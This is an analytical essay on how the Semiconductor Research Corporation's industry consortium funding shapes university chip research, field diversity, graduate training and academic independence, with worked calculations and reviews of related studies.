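The shares also don't show how many dollars the members spent on each horizon, since thirty percent of a large programme can be more than all of a small one. The total was small by the industry's standards. Welser's *Testimony before the House Committee on Science, Space and Technology* (2011) put industry's support for university research through SRC at $240 million from 2005 to 2010, or about $40 million a year. US chip companies spent about $25 billion on their own research and development in 2010 alone. They could easily have afforded more long-term university research, so cost alone does not explain why they wanted others to pay for most of it.

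A more likely explanation is that companies saw such research as the government's job. Welser, who directed NRI, told Congress that industry did mainly near-term work and that the federal government was the main funder of long-term university research. The National Academies had made a similar observation in 2003 and expressed some concern, because federal research spending was growing more slowly than private spending. The industry has continued to ask for public money for long-term research. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Advancing Semiconductor Research Report* (2022) called for two new federally funded programmes, one for chips and one for packaging, to work on technologies 5 to 15 years from production.

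### The search for a new switch

NRI is the strongest evidence that members would support more than near-term research. In 2005 it began searching for a replacement for the silicon transistor, a goal deliberately set beyond the industry roadmap. In 2011 it funded work at 35 US universities, and GlobalFoundries, IBM, Intel, Micron and Texas Instruments were contributing millions of dollars a year, according to Welser. NRI refunded a small part of this money to companies that assigned a researcher to the programme full time.

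The programme had to judge unfamiliar devices that relied on different physical effects, so a company engineer who understood one might know little about another. NRI therefore benchmarked the proposed devices on measures such as switching speed and energy use. According to the project summary on Grantome, from a study that used SRC's archives and 38 interviews, this helped companies and professors develop a common language and common goals. NRI also brought in many researchers who had never worked with SRC before.

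NRI is limited evidence for two reasons. Companies paid at most 30 percent of the cost, so the programme shows that they would join a long-term search for a new switch, but not that they would have paid for one themselves. The search also had a purpose that every member could recognise, because they all made or used silicon transistors and expected to reach a physical limit in shrinking them. SRC called the work "goal-oriented, basic-science research". The imaginary Professor B, who wanted to know why certain stacked crystals become superconducting, would have needed to argue that the answer might lead to a switch.

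Within those limits, the members accepted a good deal of risk. When Khan finished his thesis in December 2017, twelve years after NRI began, no one had found a successor to the silicon transistor. He credits NRI with coordinating the direction of research on new devices, but doubts that it and the industry's other institutions were adequate to the problem. NRI was also small next to the federal programmes in the same field. On that reading, the companies correctly identified a distant problem but spent too little on it.

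## Whether consortium money narrows a field

The search for a new switch brought in many researchers who had never worked with the Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC). Whether that made electronics research more varied depends on what they would otherwise have studied, and on whether anyone took over the subjects they left. A consortium's own records are not enough to determine this, because they cover only the projects it funded.

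### One researcher and a whole field

Narrowing is a fall in the variety of questions a field works on. It differs from redirecting one researcher, and either can happen without the other. Suppose the imaginary Professor B gives up the question about superconducting crystals and studies electrical contacts to win an SRC contract. The money has redirected B, but if a physicist elsewhere takes up the crystals with a federal grant, the field still covers both questions.

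Now suppose Professor B never applies and keeps working on the crystals, while Professor A, who always wanted to study contacts, keeps winning consortium funding. Nobody has changed topic, but after ten years A's former students may run five laboratories and B's may run none. Asking professors whether a sponsor ever pressed them to change their research would not reveal this shift.

Consortium money can narrow a field in at least three ways. The most visible is that researchers change topic, either openly or by reframing an old interest in the sponsor's terms, as B might.

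Funded groups can also grow faster than others. A project worth $150,000 a year pays for people and materials that a group whose question isn't on the consortium's list has to do without. The funded group publishes more, which helps it win the next grant, while the other group stays the same size.

The slowest route is through students, who tend to join groups that can pay them. Some later become professors and keep working on the funded topic. When a specialist in an unfunded topic retires, the department may find several good candidates in the funded topic and none in the other. The field could stay narrower for decades after the funding ends.

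However, a consortium can fund a topic and still have trouble recruiting students to work on it. SRC's chief executive, Younkin (2022), warned in *The Roaring 20s*, a talk to an engineering workshop, that the supply of talent had "started to dry up, significantly". Students were not drawn to the story of chips that simply keep shrinking.

### Counting topics

A simple measure helps to keep these cases apart. The effective number of topics is one divided by the sum of the squared shares, where a topic's share is the fraction of the field's researchers who work on it:

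N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

N is 1 if everyone works on one topic and 10 if researchers divide evenly among ten. If they divide unevenly among the ten, N falls between 1 and 10, because squaring gives the largest topics most of the weight. Economists use the same sum of squares to measure how far a few firms dominate a market.

Suppose a hundred researchers work on ten topics, with ten people on each. Every share is 0.1, the squares add up to 0.1, and N is 10. A consortium then funds two topics, and 40 researchers move into them, five from each of the other eight. The two funded topics now have 30 people each, and the other eight have five each. The squares now add up to 2 × 0.3² + 8 × 0.05² = 0.20, so N falls to 5, although all ten topics still have people working on them.

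If 40 newcomers join the two funded topics instead, the field grows to 140 people. The funded topics again have 30 each, but the others keep ten each. The squared shares add up to about 0.133, so N falls only to about 7.5.

| What happens | People on each of the two funded topics | People on each of the other eight | Effective number of topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 10 | 10 |
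| 40 researchers switch to the funded topics | 30 | 5 | 5 |
| 40 newcomers join the funded topics | 30 | 10 | about 7.5 |
| 40 specialists in other topics retire, and their successors train in the funded ones | 30 | 5 | 5 |

The last row ends at the same effective number as the second, even though nobody in it changed topic. A field can therefore lose variety without a sponsor putting pressure on anyone, so a low effective number doesn't show that there was pressure.

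It is debatable whether the newcomers' case is a loss. If progress on a question depends on how many people study it, the eight unfunded topics are no worse off, since each still has its ten researchers. If the unfunded topics compete with the funded ones for journal space, students and academic posts, a smaller share may hurt them in time. The effective number falls either way because it measures shares, so a critic who relies on it should also say how many people each topic has lost.

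The result also depends on how finely one divides the topics. Chip packaging includes heat removal, solder joints and antennas, so money for it would look like concentration if packaging counts as one topic and might look like variety if it counts as several.

A targeted grant can also increase variety. If a field has nine topics with ten researchers each and a neglected tenth with only two, the effective number of topics is about 9.4. It rises to 10 if a consortium pays for eight more researchers in the neglected topic.

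### How a field can shift though nobody is corrupt

Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, argue that industry money can shift a field towards a sponsor's interests even if every scientist in it is honest and the money changes nobody's mind. They call this mechanism industrial selection. It differs from the usual worry, which is that the money tempts scientists to favour the sponsor.

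One example comes from medicine. In the late 1970s cardiologists disagreed about how to test drugs for irregular heartbeats. A group around Bernard Lown at Harvard judged a drug by whether patients survived, which took years to establish. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle judged it by whether the heartbeat became more regular, which took days or weeks. Drug companies chose to fund researchers who used the quick method.

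Morganroth had held the same views before the companies arrived. But industry-funded researchers could now publish a great deal, and they later wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels. Researchers without industry money also adopted the quick method. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous tests, the companies cancelled the contracts and funded other researchers. In 1989 a large trial showed that the drugs raised patients' risk of dying.

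A critic could still suspect that the money had influenced people without their noticing. To rule that out, Holman and Bruner built a computer model in which money cannot influence scientists that way. In their simulations, 20 scientists choose between two options, such as giving a drug or withholding it. Withholding it succeeds 50 percent of the time, and giving it 45 percent. Each scientist repeatedly tries whichever option looks better, shares the results with colleagues, and revises their beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

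The scientists also measure success differently, and a given method may make the drug look better or worse than it is. In one set of runs, the company funds anyone whose method gives the drug a success rate above 48 percent. The money only pays for more trials in each round, say 20 or 100 on top of the 50 to 100 that scientists run without funding. It doesn't affect what they believe or how they measure success.

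From time to time a scientist leaves and is replaced by a newcomer, who copies the method of someone already in the field. The chance of copying a given scientist is proportional to the number of trials that scientist runs. If all 19 remaining scientists run 75 trials, each has about a 5 percent chance of passing on their method. If one of them has funding for 100 more, that person's chance rises to about 11 percent. Over many replacements, the funded methods spread.

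In the model, even modest funding made the scientists significantly less likely to settle on the better option, and larger grants reduced the likelihood further. Funding had no such effect when all the scientists used the same method, because the company then had nobody to favour. The effect therefore depends on disagreement within the field, and it arises because the sponsor funds scientists who already agree with it.

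The model convincingly explains how funded groups can grow and reproduce themselves, but it is weaker evidence that funding narrows a field. Newcomers in the model always copy an existing method, so in a community of 20, chance alone will gradually eliminate methods even without company money. The funding mainly affects which ones survive. A real field also gets new questions from other disciplines and from experiments that go wrong, which the model leaves out.

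The comparison with SRC is also imperfect because the drug company gains when scientists reach the wrong conclusion. A chip maker that pays for research on contacts wants contacts that work, and it would lose money on a factory built around a false result. Schöppl, in *Industry influencing collective scientific reasoning*, uses a less simplified model and still finds industry influence a plausible threat to scientists' joint reasoning. In that model too, however, the influence either obscures the truth or misleads. The comparison does hold for SRC in one respect, which is that productive groups train more successors. Member companies could change which topics a field pursues this way without wanting any false results.

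### Microelectronics since the 1960s

The evidence closest to SRC's field is historical. In *The Long Arm of Moore's Law*, Mody (2016) argues that the needs of the US chip industry helped to turn American science towards short-term and commercial aims. Moore's law is the observation that the number of components that can profitably fit on a chip doubles about every two years. Mody treats it as a prophecy that companies and researchers worked to fulfil. He uses archives and interviews to trace how their efforts changed universities.

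Much of the change came before SRC. From the mid-1960s, cuts in defence funding and political pressure to be relevant to society were already pushing academic chip researchers towards civilian uses. When companies later cut back their basic research, some of their scientists moved to universities, and Mody found that they brought an applied focus and a network of industrial contacts. Many founded or led the new academic centres. These professors knew what companies wanted without reading a research needs document, so the field might have moved towards industry's problems even without SRC's contracts.

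Other universities then copied the centres. Heinze (2018), reviewing Mody's book, traces the pattern to local experiments, above all at Cornell, MIT, Berkeley and Stanford, and stresses that there was no master plan. Three of those four universities were also among SRC's largest early contract holders. If other departments imitated the universities where SRC concentrated its money, SRC's agenda could have reached departments it didn't fund. That is a guess, though, since departments had many reasons to imitate Stanford.

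Some of Mody's findings are evidence against narrowing. The same history includes communities that pursued radical alternatives to silicon, such as molecular electronics. In the 1990s, manufacturing became more specialised and academics had less to contribute to it, while federal money for the life sciences grew quickly. From the late 1980s onwards, chip researchers increasingly worked with biologists and founded biotechnology companies. People who had learned to make tiny structures for the chip industry used that skill on research questions that chip makers had not set.

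Mody gives good evidence that industry changed the direction of academic research, but mixed evidence on whether it reduced the variety of that research. Mody does not count topics or compare microelectronics with a similar field that lacked a powerful industry. The study also cannot separate SRC's influence from that of the centres, the defence cuts and the scientists who changed employers.

SRC's packaging programme shows how hard it is to infer from a programme's growth that a field has narrowed. Younkin reported in a talk that the programme had grown by 867 percent in five years, to nearly ten times its former size. His slides do not specify whether that means money, projects or people. By 2022 the programme had 33 projects, 37 faculty members and 53 students at 15 universities. If the figure refers to projects, the programme had only three or four five years earlier.

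Growth on that scale shows that members can quickly change what SRC pays for. Whether it narrowed chip research depends on what the 37 faculty members studied before. Some may have given up other topics, and others may have studied heat or solder for years without SRC funding. Younkin described applied research on advanced packaging as limited in the United States. If packaging was neglected, the extra money may have made chip research more balanced, at least at first.

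The projects also varied. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, used intense simulated sunlight to turn part of a plastic circuit base into a material that conducts heat better. Others at Georgia Tech built antennas into chip packages, and a team at Purdue studied how electric current damages solder joints about a quarter as wide as a hair. But 29 of the programme's 53 students belonged to a single centre that involved just two universities.

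### What happens in other fields

The best-known measurement of industry's effect on variety contradicts the critics. The sociologist James Evans studied research on *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small flowering plant that is a standard subject in genetics. According to *Industry collaboration enhances academic science, sociologist finds* (2010), he mapped more than 18,000 articles by their shared themes, methods and citations, then compared the map with who had funded each article.

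Government-funded articles tended to cluster around established themes and theories. Industry-funded articles strayed further from these and more often used new techniques, examined new combinations of genes or investigated processes that nobody had explored. Evans concluded that industry leads academic scientists "to know less about more". The proposed explanation is that scientists award government grants to one another, so applicants have little reason to depart from the theories their reviewers share. Companies care less about theory and will pay for a surprising result if it might be profitable.

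An earlier, 2006 version of the study tested the two halves of this claim separately. AcaWiki's summary of that version, *Industry collaboration and theory in academic science*, reports strong support for the idea that industry makes academics more exploratory, but more modest support for the idea that government funding makes them more inclined to confirm existing work.

This may not be cause and effect, because companies could have sought out scientists who already worked away from the hubs, just as drug companies sought out Morganroth. The money could then have enlarged the unusual groups without making anyone more adventurous. That might not matter much for the variety of the field, since the money would still have moved resources away from the crowded centre.

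A bigger problem is that SRC works differently from a company that signs its own contract with a plant biologist. Companies that each follow their own hunches may send professors in different directions. SRC's members aim for consensus, so in that respect they are more like the government review panels in Evans's account than like the companies. Evans's result is therefore good reason to doubt that industry money always narrows a field, but it gives little reason to expect that a consortium will widen one.

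Another way to study the question is to see what happens when public funding is cut. In *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, Babina, He and colleagues (2023) followed people who worked on research grants at 22 US universities from 2001 to 2017. They identified 61 federal programmes whose funding fell by at least 40 percent in a year and later recovered. They compared about 1,300 people who had relied mainly on those programmes with 16,700 who had relied on 210 programmes without such a cut. Because the cuts were sudden and temporary, they probably reflected budget politics more than a loss of scientific promise.

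After a cut, the affected researchers' federal funding fell by about 28 percent, but their total funding fell by 14 percent, partly because private money rose by 29 percent in fields that received any. Their publications dropped by about 15 percent, and the lost papers tended to be the more basic and more heavily cited ones. Their chance of being named as an inventor on a patent in a given year roughly doubled, from an average of 0.23 percent. The extra patents tended to attract fewer citations and to influence a narrower range of later inventions.

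A drop in funding alone does not easily explain the rise in patents, since researchers with less money would be expected to produce less of everything. Babina and colleagues think the change of sponsor mattered, because companies' contracts often give them broad rights over the results. When a patent went to a private firm, that firm was also the researcher's funder more than 40 percent of the time, compared with 1.6 percent under random matching.

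This is stronger causal evidence than either Mody or Evans can provide, but it addresses a different question. A field can do more applied research and still cover as many topics. The publication data cover only biomedicine, and the private money includes grants from non-profit organisations. SRC's members also share the rights to results. The study suggests that industry money does not fully replace federal money, but it provides little evidence about what happens when a consortium adds its money to an unchanged federal budget.

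Researchers in the programmes that lost funding also became about 30 percent less likely to work at a university. A field can therefore become less varied when a topic's main sponsor withdraws, because the topic can lose its specialists even if they aren't leaving for a rival topic. The government made the cuts in the study, but consortium members who drop a need from their list might have the same effect on a speciality that depends on their funding.

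### Federal agencies steer research too

One objection is that every funder steers research. MIT's faculty made this point in *New Roles for Universities in Information Technology R&D*, defending industry money as a counterweight to the interests of federal agencies. They had a stake in keeping that money, and not all of it came from SRC, but federal funding is still the right comparison for consortium funding.

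Whether a second sponsor widens the field depends on how far its choices overlap with the first sponsor's. Suppose a federal agency's grants produced the earlier field, in which 30 people work on each of two topics and five on each of the other eight, giving an effective number of 5. If a consortium then pays for 20 newcomers and splits them evenly between two of the neglected topics, the effective number rises to 6. It falls to about 4.2 if the consortium splits them evenly between the two topics the agency already favours.

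The MIT argument is therefore strongest when companies and agencies want different things. In 1983 they often did, because much of the federal money for chips went to military needs. SRC has since tied much of its programme to federal partners. In early 2022, according to Younkin, it was running about $50 million a year of research with DARPA and about $10 million with two civilian agencies. The programme that industry funded largely by itself received $30 million a year. So two-thirds of the money went to programmes where companies and agencies had to agree on topics.

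Joint programmes may still support research that neither industry nor government would have paid for alone, as happened with the search for a new switch. But they do less to offset industry's influence on a field, because a professor whose idea has failed to interest SRC's members has fewer other sources of funding if the relevant agency has already committed its money to the same themes.

Government funding may even reinforce a sponsor's choices without any agreement between the two. Holman and Bruner added a public agency to their model and had it fund the most productive scientists. This made matters worse, because scientists with company money ran more trials and so were more likely to qualify for public money too, and the company's favoured methods spread even faster. The results improved significantly when the agency judged scientists only on work the company had not paid for.

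That remedy would be awkward to apply to chip research. A reviewer at the National Science Foundation would have to disregard an applicant's SRC-funded papers, which may be among the applicant's best. Many projects also have several sponsors. SRC and DARPA both funded the Los Angeles work on heat-conducting circuit bases, for example, and a reviewer could hardly separate one sponsor's share of the result from the other's. It would be simpler for an agency to reserve some grants for topics that appear on no consortium's list.

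## What happens to graduate training

Students who carry out a consortium's research may have more at stake in its choice of topic than their professors do. A professor can move to another question when a contract ends, but a doctoral student usually writes one thesis, and its subject affects which jobs come next. In the 1980s, Kenney warned in *The Ethical Dilemmas of University-Industry Collaborations* that a university that became a research institution for industry might not adequately train the next generation of scientists.

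That criticism is easier to test if bent training is separated from training that merely suits an employer. Training is bent if it deprives the student of breadth of knowledge, a say in the choice of thesis, freedom to publish, or later career options. A student who learns exactly what chip firms want may lose none of these.

The risk of narrow training is clearest when a university works with a single company. *The Benefits (and Limitations) of Semiconductor-University Collaborations* (Matthews, 2020) describes a talent programme run by the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC, in which students follow a company-approved curriculum. Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea offers a curriculum designed around Samsung's needs. Matthews worries that students who learn on one company's products may be less fluent with those of other companies.

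That worry applies less to the Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC), because it funds only precompetitive research. A student who learns to measure electrical contacts on an SRC project can take the skill to any member company, or to a chip maker that never joined. The skill may still be worth little outside the chip industry.

### From a list of needs to a thesis

Suppose a doctoral student joins the laboratory of the imaginary Professor A in January 2024, when A's contract on contacts to 2D crystals begins. The members have already listed the problem, and A has already promised to compare six metals in the first year. The student can still decide how to deposit the metals and explain their differences, and perhaps which side question to turn into a chapter. The members and A settled most of the thesis subject before the student arrived, even though no company assigned it.

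The connection is stronger because the Semiconductor Research Corporation's (SRC's) three-year contracts are about as long as a doctoral research project. In its 2011 comments, SRC described three years as covering most of a student's doctoral training, which leaves some time for courses at the start. A student who joins A's project in its first month can finish the research as the contract ends, but one who joins a year later will probably need A to win a renewal.

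SRC also advised that all parties keep the right to end or redirect the work each year, if researchers failed to perform or budgets changed drastically. That is a reasonable precaution for a company, but it could leave a student halfway through a thesis without funding. According to *New Roles for Universities in Information Technology R&D*, MIT's administrators regarded the mismatch between graduate students' multiyear projects and the market's shorter deadlines as a basic issue in any agreement with industry. MIT sometimes declined projects because their time frames did not suit it.

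Doctoral students funded by government, like those funded by industry, depend on their sponsor's continued interest. The Association of American Universities (AAU) reports that abrupt grant terminations and stalled renewals have forced doctoral students to abandon their thesis work and find new advisers. Some will finish more than a year late.

Students on SRC projects also get to know possible employers through liaisons from member companies, who mentor them. *JUMP 2.0 Overview* (Younkin, 2023) reports that the university centres SRC launched with DARPA in 2013 involved 1,218 students and 157 liaisons, or about eight students per liaison. The programme that followed in 2018 had 1,593 students and 542 liaisons, or about three students per liaison. The figures don't show how often students and liaisons spoke.

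In 2011 SRC recommended telling members' hiring managers which students were close to graduating. It also suggested an annual conference where students would present their work to an audience that included recruiters. More recently, SRC has had students list their SRC research on LinkedIn, where recruiters can search for them.

SRC has described hiring these students as, "in some sense", the most effective way to transfer technology to its members. Its case studies help explain why. Research that ended up in a product typically took 10 to 12 years to get there, while a graduate could start work at once.

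Member companies have a reason to want broadly trained graduates. An engineer hired at 28 may work for decades after the contact problem has stopped mattering, so a firm should want its engineers to understand more than six metals. But SRC also promised its members graduates who were "ready to hit the ground running", which favours skills a company can use in the first month.

### How many students, and where they went

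SRC's later student totals are much larger than the 202 of May 1984, but they do not all count the same thing.

| Date | Students | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 5,586 | SRC's core programme since its founding |
| 2008 | 6,976 | SRC's core programme since its founding |
| 2011 | nearly 9,000 | all years since the founding |
| 2011 | 1,500 | students supported annually |
| 2022 | more than 15,000 | all years since the founding |
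| 2022 | about 1,500 | students funded at the time |

The first two totals come from testimony to Congress by Welser (2007, 2008), who directed SRC's search for a new switch. They are hard to reconcile. In a single year the total rose by 1,390 students, and research funds rose from $854 million to more than $1 billion. Yet three years later, in 2011, Welser put the funds at just over $1.2 billion. The 2008 figures probably included programmes or money missing from the 2007 figures.

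The 2022 figures come from a letter to Congress by SRC's chief executive, Younkin (2022). The cumulative total of students grew by about 6,000 between 2011 and 2022, or some 550 a year. If SRC was funding 1,500 students at any one time, the average student stayed for roughly 1,500 ÷ 550, or about 2.7 years. That is close to the length of one contract, as expected given the link between contracts and theses.

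In SRC's more recent counts, a rising number of scholars need not mean more doctorates. SRC now uses the term "Research Scholar" for anyone from an associate-degree student to a postdoctoral researcher who takes part in its programmes, including people who graduated within the past two years. Scholars need not receive money from SRC. A joint programme with the National Science Foundation (NSF) was expected to add more than 600 undergraduates over five years.

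The main evidence on where students go when they graduate is a single sentence from 2011, in which SRC stated that about two thirds of its students took a position with a member company or in academia. SRC added that it did not require anyone to work for a member.

That figure cannot show how many graduates the members gained, because it combines those hired by members with those hired by universities. Out of 100 graduates, members might have hired 60 and universities six, or members 20 and universities 46. SRC clearly knew that the distinction mattered, because in the same document it advised new consortia to track separately the graduates who went to members, other firms in the industry, firms in other industries, universities, government and non-profit organisations.

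Even a separate figure for members would not show how much SRC had contributed, because its members included some of the largest employers of chip engineers and might have hired many of the students anyway. Suppose members hired 45 of every 100 SRC students, and would have hired 40 of 100 similar students whose professors had only federal grants. If the SRC students would have earned the same doctorates on federal money, SRC's funding gained the members five recruits. If SRC's money drew all 100 into chip research from unrelated subjects, the members could reasonably credit it with nearly all 45. SRC's statement is consistent with either case.

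Graduates counted under "academia" may also benefit members. SRC noted that some graduates who became professors later won SRC contracts themselves, and they would then train more students on the members' problems.

Other accounts of where students went are vaguer. Georgia Tech reports that SRC funded 95 of its graduate students and that many later worked for member companies. Younkin told Congress that SRC's 15,000 former students had become the technical workforce of leading microelectronics companies. This is too sweeping, because SRC itself had earlier said that some went to universities and government. Younkin was also asking Congress to pass a bill that would spend $250 million on training for the industry.

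### Studies of sponsored students

Slaughter, Campbell and colleagues (2002) describe the arrangement more harshly in the subtitle of *The "Traffic" in Graduate Students*, which calls graduate students "tokens of exchange" between industry and universities. The phrase suggests that students are part of what companies and professors trade with each other.

SRC's language sometimes fits that description. Welser told Congress that the search for a new switch had two main outputs, research results and students. But students may still get an excellent education when a sponsor regards them as an output, so the language alone doesn't show that they are worse off.

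*Unintended consequences of cooperative research* (Behrens and Gray, 2001) examines how industry sponsorship affects graduate students, including their climate for academic freedom. Isolating this effect requires comparing at least three groups of students: those with industry sponsors, those with government sponsors and those with none. If both sponsored groups have less choice of thesis topic than the unsponsored group, the likely cause is sponsorship in general. Industry sponsorship is the likelier cause if industry-sponsored students have less choice than government-sponsored students.

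Students also sort themselves into these groups. Those who want to work in industry may look for a professor with company contacts. They have a financial reason to, since in every broad field, people who earned US doctorates in 2024 and had industry jobs lined up expected higher median salaries than those heading for academic posts. If SRC students more often join companies, it may be because they already wanted to before they met a liaison.

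*Funding the U.S. Scientific Training Ecosystem* finds that the federal government is by far the largest supporter of doctoral training, as well as of university research in general. The study uses data on nearly all US science and engineering doctorates since 1950, and it also identifies the universities and fields where industry pays for a larger share of the training. Researchers could use such data to compare the careers of students in the same department who had different sponsors, which SRC's totals do not allow.

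Conventional doctoral training also reflects an employer's influence. UIDP, an organisation that brings universities and companies together, argues that US doctoral programmes are designed to prepare students for academic careers. If it is right, students trained without any company's involvement are also being prepared for a particular employer, the university. UIDP has an interest in making this argument, because it is developing a model in which companies help to pay for doctorates.

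A new federal programme will go further than SRC in tying theses to companies. According to Higher Ed Dive, NSF is spending $47 million on a trial of four-year doctorates in which students spend at least a year doing dissertation research at a company's site. The university pays for the first year and NSF pays for the rest, while companies match funds for the research at their sites. A student could depend on one firm's equipment and priorities, which brings back the concern about breadth that a consortium partly avoids.

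### A good job but no choice of thesis

Suppose the student in A's laboratory does well. One member company supplies wafers that the university could not have made, and an engineer there answers the student's questions every month. Another member offers the student a job before the thesis is complete. But the student had wanted to find out why certain stacked crystals become superconducting, which is Professor B's question, and A's contract did not allow for that work.

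This student has lost a say in the choice of thesis. The wafers and the job don't restore that say, even if most people would accept the exchange. SRC's responsibility for this depends on what the alternatives were. Without SRC, A might have had a federal grant to study another problem in materials, and the student would still have been assigned a thesis. If B also had a paid place and the student preferred A's laboratory for the job prospects, the student did choose, but at an earlier stage than the critics have in mind.

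The criticism is much stronger if B had no money to offer because the department's sponsors all favoured problems like A's. The student could then pursue the other question only by giving up a salary, so the narrowing of the field was a loss to that student too.

Funding students directly instead of through their professors can ease the problem. In 2026 SRC began managing a scholarship and fellowship programme for Intel, open to universities in four states where the company has large operations. Intel (2026) says the money supports master's and doctoral students in semiconductor-related disciplines. These terms limit the subject and the place, whereas A's contract also sets the research question. The programme would not have helped a student who wanted to study superconductivity for its own sake.

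The effect on the breadth of training is harder to judge. A student who compares metals learns to grow thin films, measure small currents and find out why a sample failed, and those skills transfer well. Detailed knowledge of one crystal is riskier, because the industry could abandon the material soon after the student graduates. A physicist who spent the same years on superconductivity would run a similar risk and have fewer companies to apply to.

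Publication matters more to this student than to A, who already has a reputation. Even a short delay while A discloses a patentable invention to SRC can hurt a student who needs a paper in time for a job application.

On balance, the student's training was skewed in one respect but served its purpose in most others. It would be wrong to call the training harmful without knowing whether anyone else would have funded the thesis the student wanted to write.

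### Students who worked on other kinds of switch

SRC trained some of its students to look beyond the standard silicon (CMOS) transistor rather than improve it. Its Nanoelectronics Research Initiative (NRI) trained students specifically "to think outside the CMOS box", according to the project summary on Grantome.

NRI is good evidence that SRC did not train students only for its members' next products, but it does not cover students elsewhere in SRC. *Overview of the Nanoelectronics Research Initiative* (Welser, 2009) describes NRI alongside the other programmes, including one meant to ensure the vitality of the current industry and another meant to extend CMOS to its limits. A student in either of those could have had a much more conventional thesis.

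Even NRI's students worked towards a goal that the sponsors had set. By the end of its first phase, NRI had used its benchmarks to narrow its focus from several dozen devices to about ten. SRC insisted that benchmarking was "a tool, not a weapon", but a student who had just started work on a rejected device might have needed a new subject. A student in the final year could still write a respectable thesis about why the device fell short.

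These students' later careers are more encouraging, though the evidence is thin. Welser told Congress that many took jobs with member companies, though he did not say how many, and that others went to universities, government or other firms. The member companies expected the devices in these students' theses to be at least ten years from sale, so they must have valued something besides knowledge they could use immediately.

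## What academic independence means under a consortium contract

Academic independence is researchers' power to choose questions and methods, and to publish, without a sponsor's consent. The contract that funds a laboratory can limit a professor's choices, and therefore a student's choice of thesis. A contract can protect some parts of this independence and give up others, so it helps to consider four powers separately: choosing the question, changing direction once work has begun, publishing the results, and keeping the money when the sponsor's plans change.

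Security of funding belongs on the list even though the usual definition leaves it out. A professor who may lose the money next year has a reason to be careful about using the other three powers.

### How the powers come apart

Suppose a wealthy donor agrees to pay Professor B for five years of work on superconducting crystals. B chose the question and may drop it for a better one, but the donor can delay any paper for a year. Under Professor A's contract with the Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC), the member companies chose the problem, but A can publish within a few months. Another professor might be free to choose the question and publish promptly, but have a contract that lets the sponsor stop paying at 30 days' notice.

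Which of these contracts offers the most independence depends on the researcher. A doctoral student who needs a paper before applying for jobs would do better under A's contract, while a tenured professor with an unfashionable idea would prefer B's.

Publication is especially important to the argument because scientists earn their reputations through it. *For Knowledge and Profit* (Cohen, Florida and Randazzese, 1996), a study of university research centres with industry funding, starts from the sociologist Robert Merton's account, in which scientists compete to be first with a discovery and can claim to be first only by disclosing it. But a company's profit may depend on keeping the same discovery from its rivals. If publication is delayed even briefly, a scientist can lose the credit to another laboratory that publishes in the meantime.

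### What SRC's terms give the professor

Professors funded by SRC have the least power over the research question, because SRC's members agree on the research needs and select the proposals. But applicants choose their own methods.

Professors' freedom to change direction depends on the programme. In 2011 the Semiconductor Research Corporation wrote that professors doing long-term research needed enough autonomy "to pursue many different paths", and it gave its nanoelectronics centres that autonomy. A professor with a single project has less freedom. If A finds in the eighth month that all six metals make poor contacts, but that the edge of the crystal conducts surprisingly well, A can raise this with the companies' liaisons. But A has promised certain reports, and the members will soon decide whether to renew the contract.

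The terms on inventions look generous to universities. As SRC described them in 2011, a university owns whatever its researchers invent on their own. Every SRC member gets a free, non-exclusive licence to use the invention. SRC pays for a patent application if the members think the invention is worth one, and otherwise the university may file one itself. The university may also license the invention to outsiders, but an outside company that wants exclusive rights usually has to compensate the consortium.

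Ownership protects the university's property more than the professor's independence. It neither helps the professor choose a question nor keeps the project going for another year. SRC said its terms gave all parties the freedom they needed to operate and publish, and noted that nearly 20 companies had grown out of research it had funded.

The terms later became stricter about inventions that a professor brings to the project. In 2011 SRC said that it would negotiate a licence if an earlier invention prevented members from using new results. MIT's *SRC Guidance to Faculty Considering Applying for SRC Funding* (2023) describes newer terms, which require professors to identify all such inventions before the contract starts. If they miss one, SRC and its members get a free licence to it, which they can extend to their customers and suppliers. They can also get a free licence to an invention that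 a professor makes during the contract with another sponsor's money, but if the professor reports it in time, members pay $10,000 for the rights.

SRC has good reason to want these licences, since a company can do little with a result if an older patent blocks its use. But start-up investors generally insist on exclusive rights, which the licences make impossible to offer. MIT therefore strongly encouraged its faculty to send SRC only proposals that did not require their earlier inventions. For a researcher who has spent ten years patenting one kind of contact, that advice rules out the most natural next project. A licence clause can thus affect which questions researchers choose, even though it doesn't mention research topics.

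### How long a paper can wait

SRC wants researchers to disclose any patentable invention before they publish, because publishing first can destroy the right to a patent in many countries. By 2023, according to MIT, researchers had to send SRC any paper, poster or set of slides at least 60 days before making it public. SRC could then delay publication by another 30 days to remove confidential information or file a patent application.

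Some delay of this kind is normal in industry contracts. UC Davis' *Research Agreements* requires that scientific results be publishable but allows a short delay while the sponsor reviews them. Model contract language from the National Academies includes a similar review. The Canadian Association of University Teachers' *Open for Business* (2013), which judges university agreements against a set of principles, also accepts a limited delay.

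| Rule | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| UC Davis policy | 30 to 60 days' delay |
| National Academies model clause | at least 45 days' notice before submission |
| Canadian Association of University Teachers principles | no more than 60 days' delay, and only for a compelling reason |
| SRC terms in 2023, according to MIT | at least 60 days' notice before publication, then up to 30 days' delay |

SRC's terms are the longest in the table, but their effect depends on what the researcher wants to publish. Journals often take months to review a paper, so if submission doesn't itself count as making the work public, SRC's 60 days can pass during that review without delaying A's paper. The model clause from the National Academies requires notice before submission, so it could delay a journal article more.

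Conferences are harder to fit in. Suppose A's student wants to present a poster on 1 June. SRC must have it by 2 April, so a result from May comes too late to include. If SRC then needs the extra 30 days to file a patent application, the student cannot show the poster until July, after the conference.

SRC's terms protect the professor's freedom to publish fairly well. Members can postpone a paper and remove confidential information from it, but nothing in MIT's summary lets them suppress a finding because they dislike it.

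### The grant that lost two years

Freedom to publish does little to help a researcher whose funding stops. In 2025 IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, reported that a scientist had lost the last two years of a three-year, $450,000 SRC grant, or $300,000 if SRC was paying in equal yearly amounts. He then received an invitation to apply to SMART USA, the digital-twin institute that SRC was setting up with federal money. To win a project there, he needed funding commitments from the institute's members, and he could not get enough.

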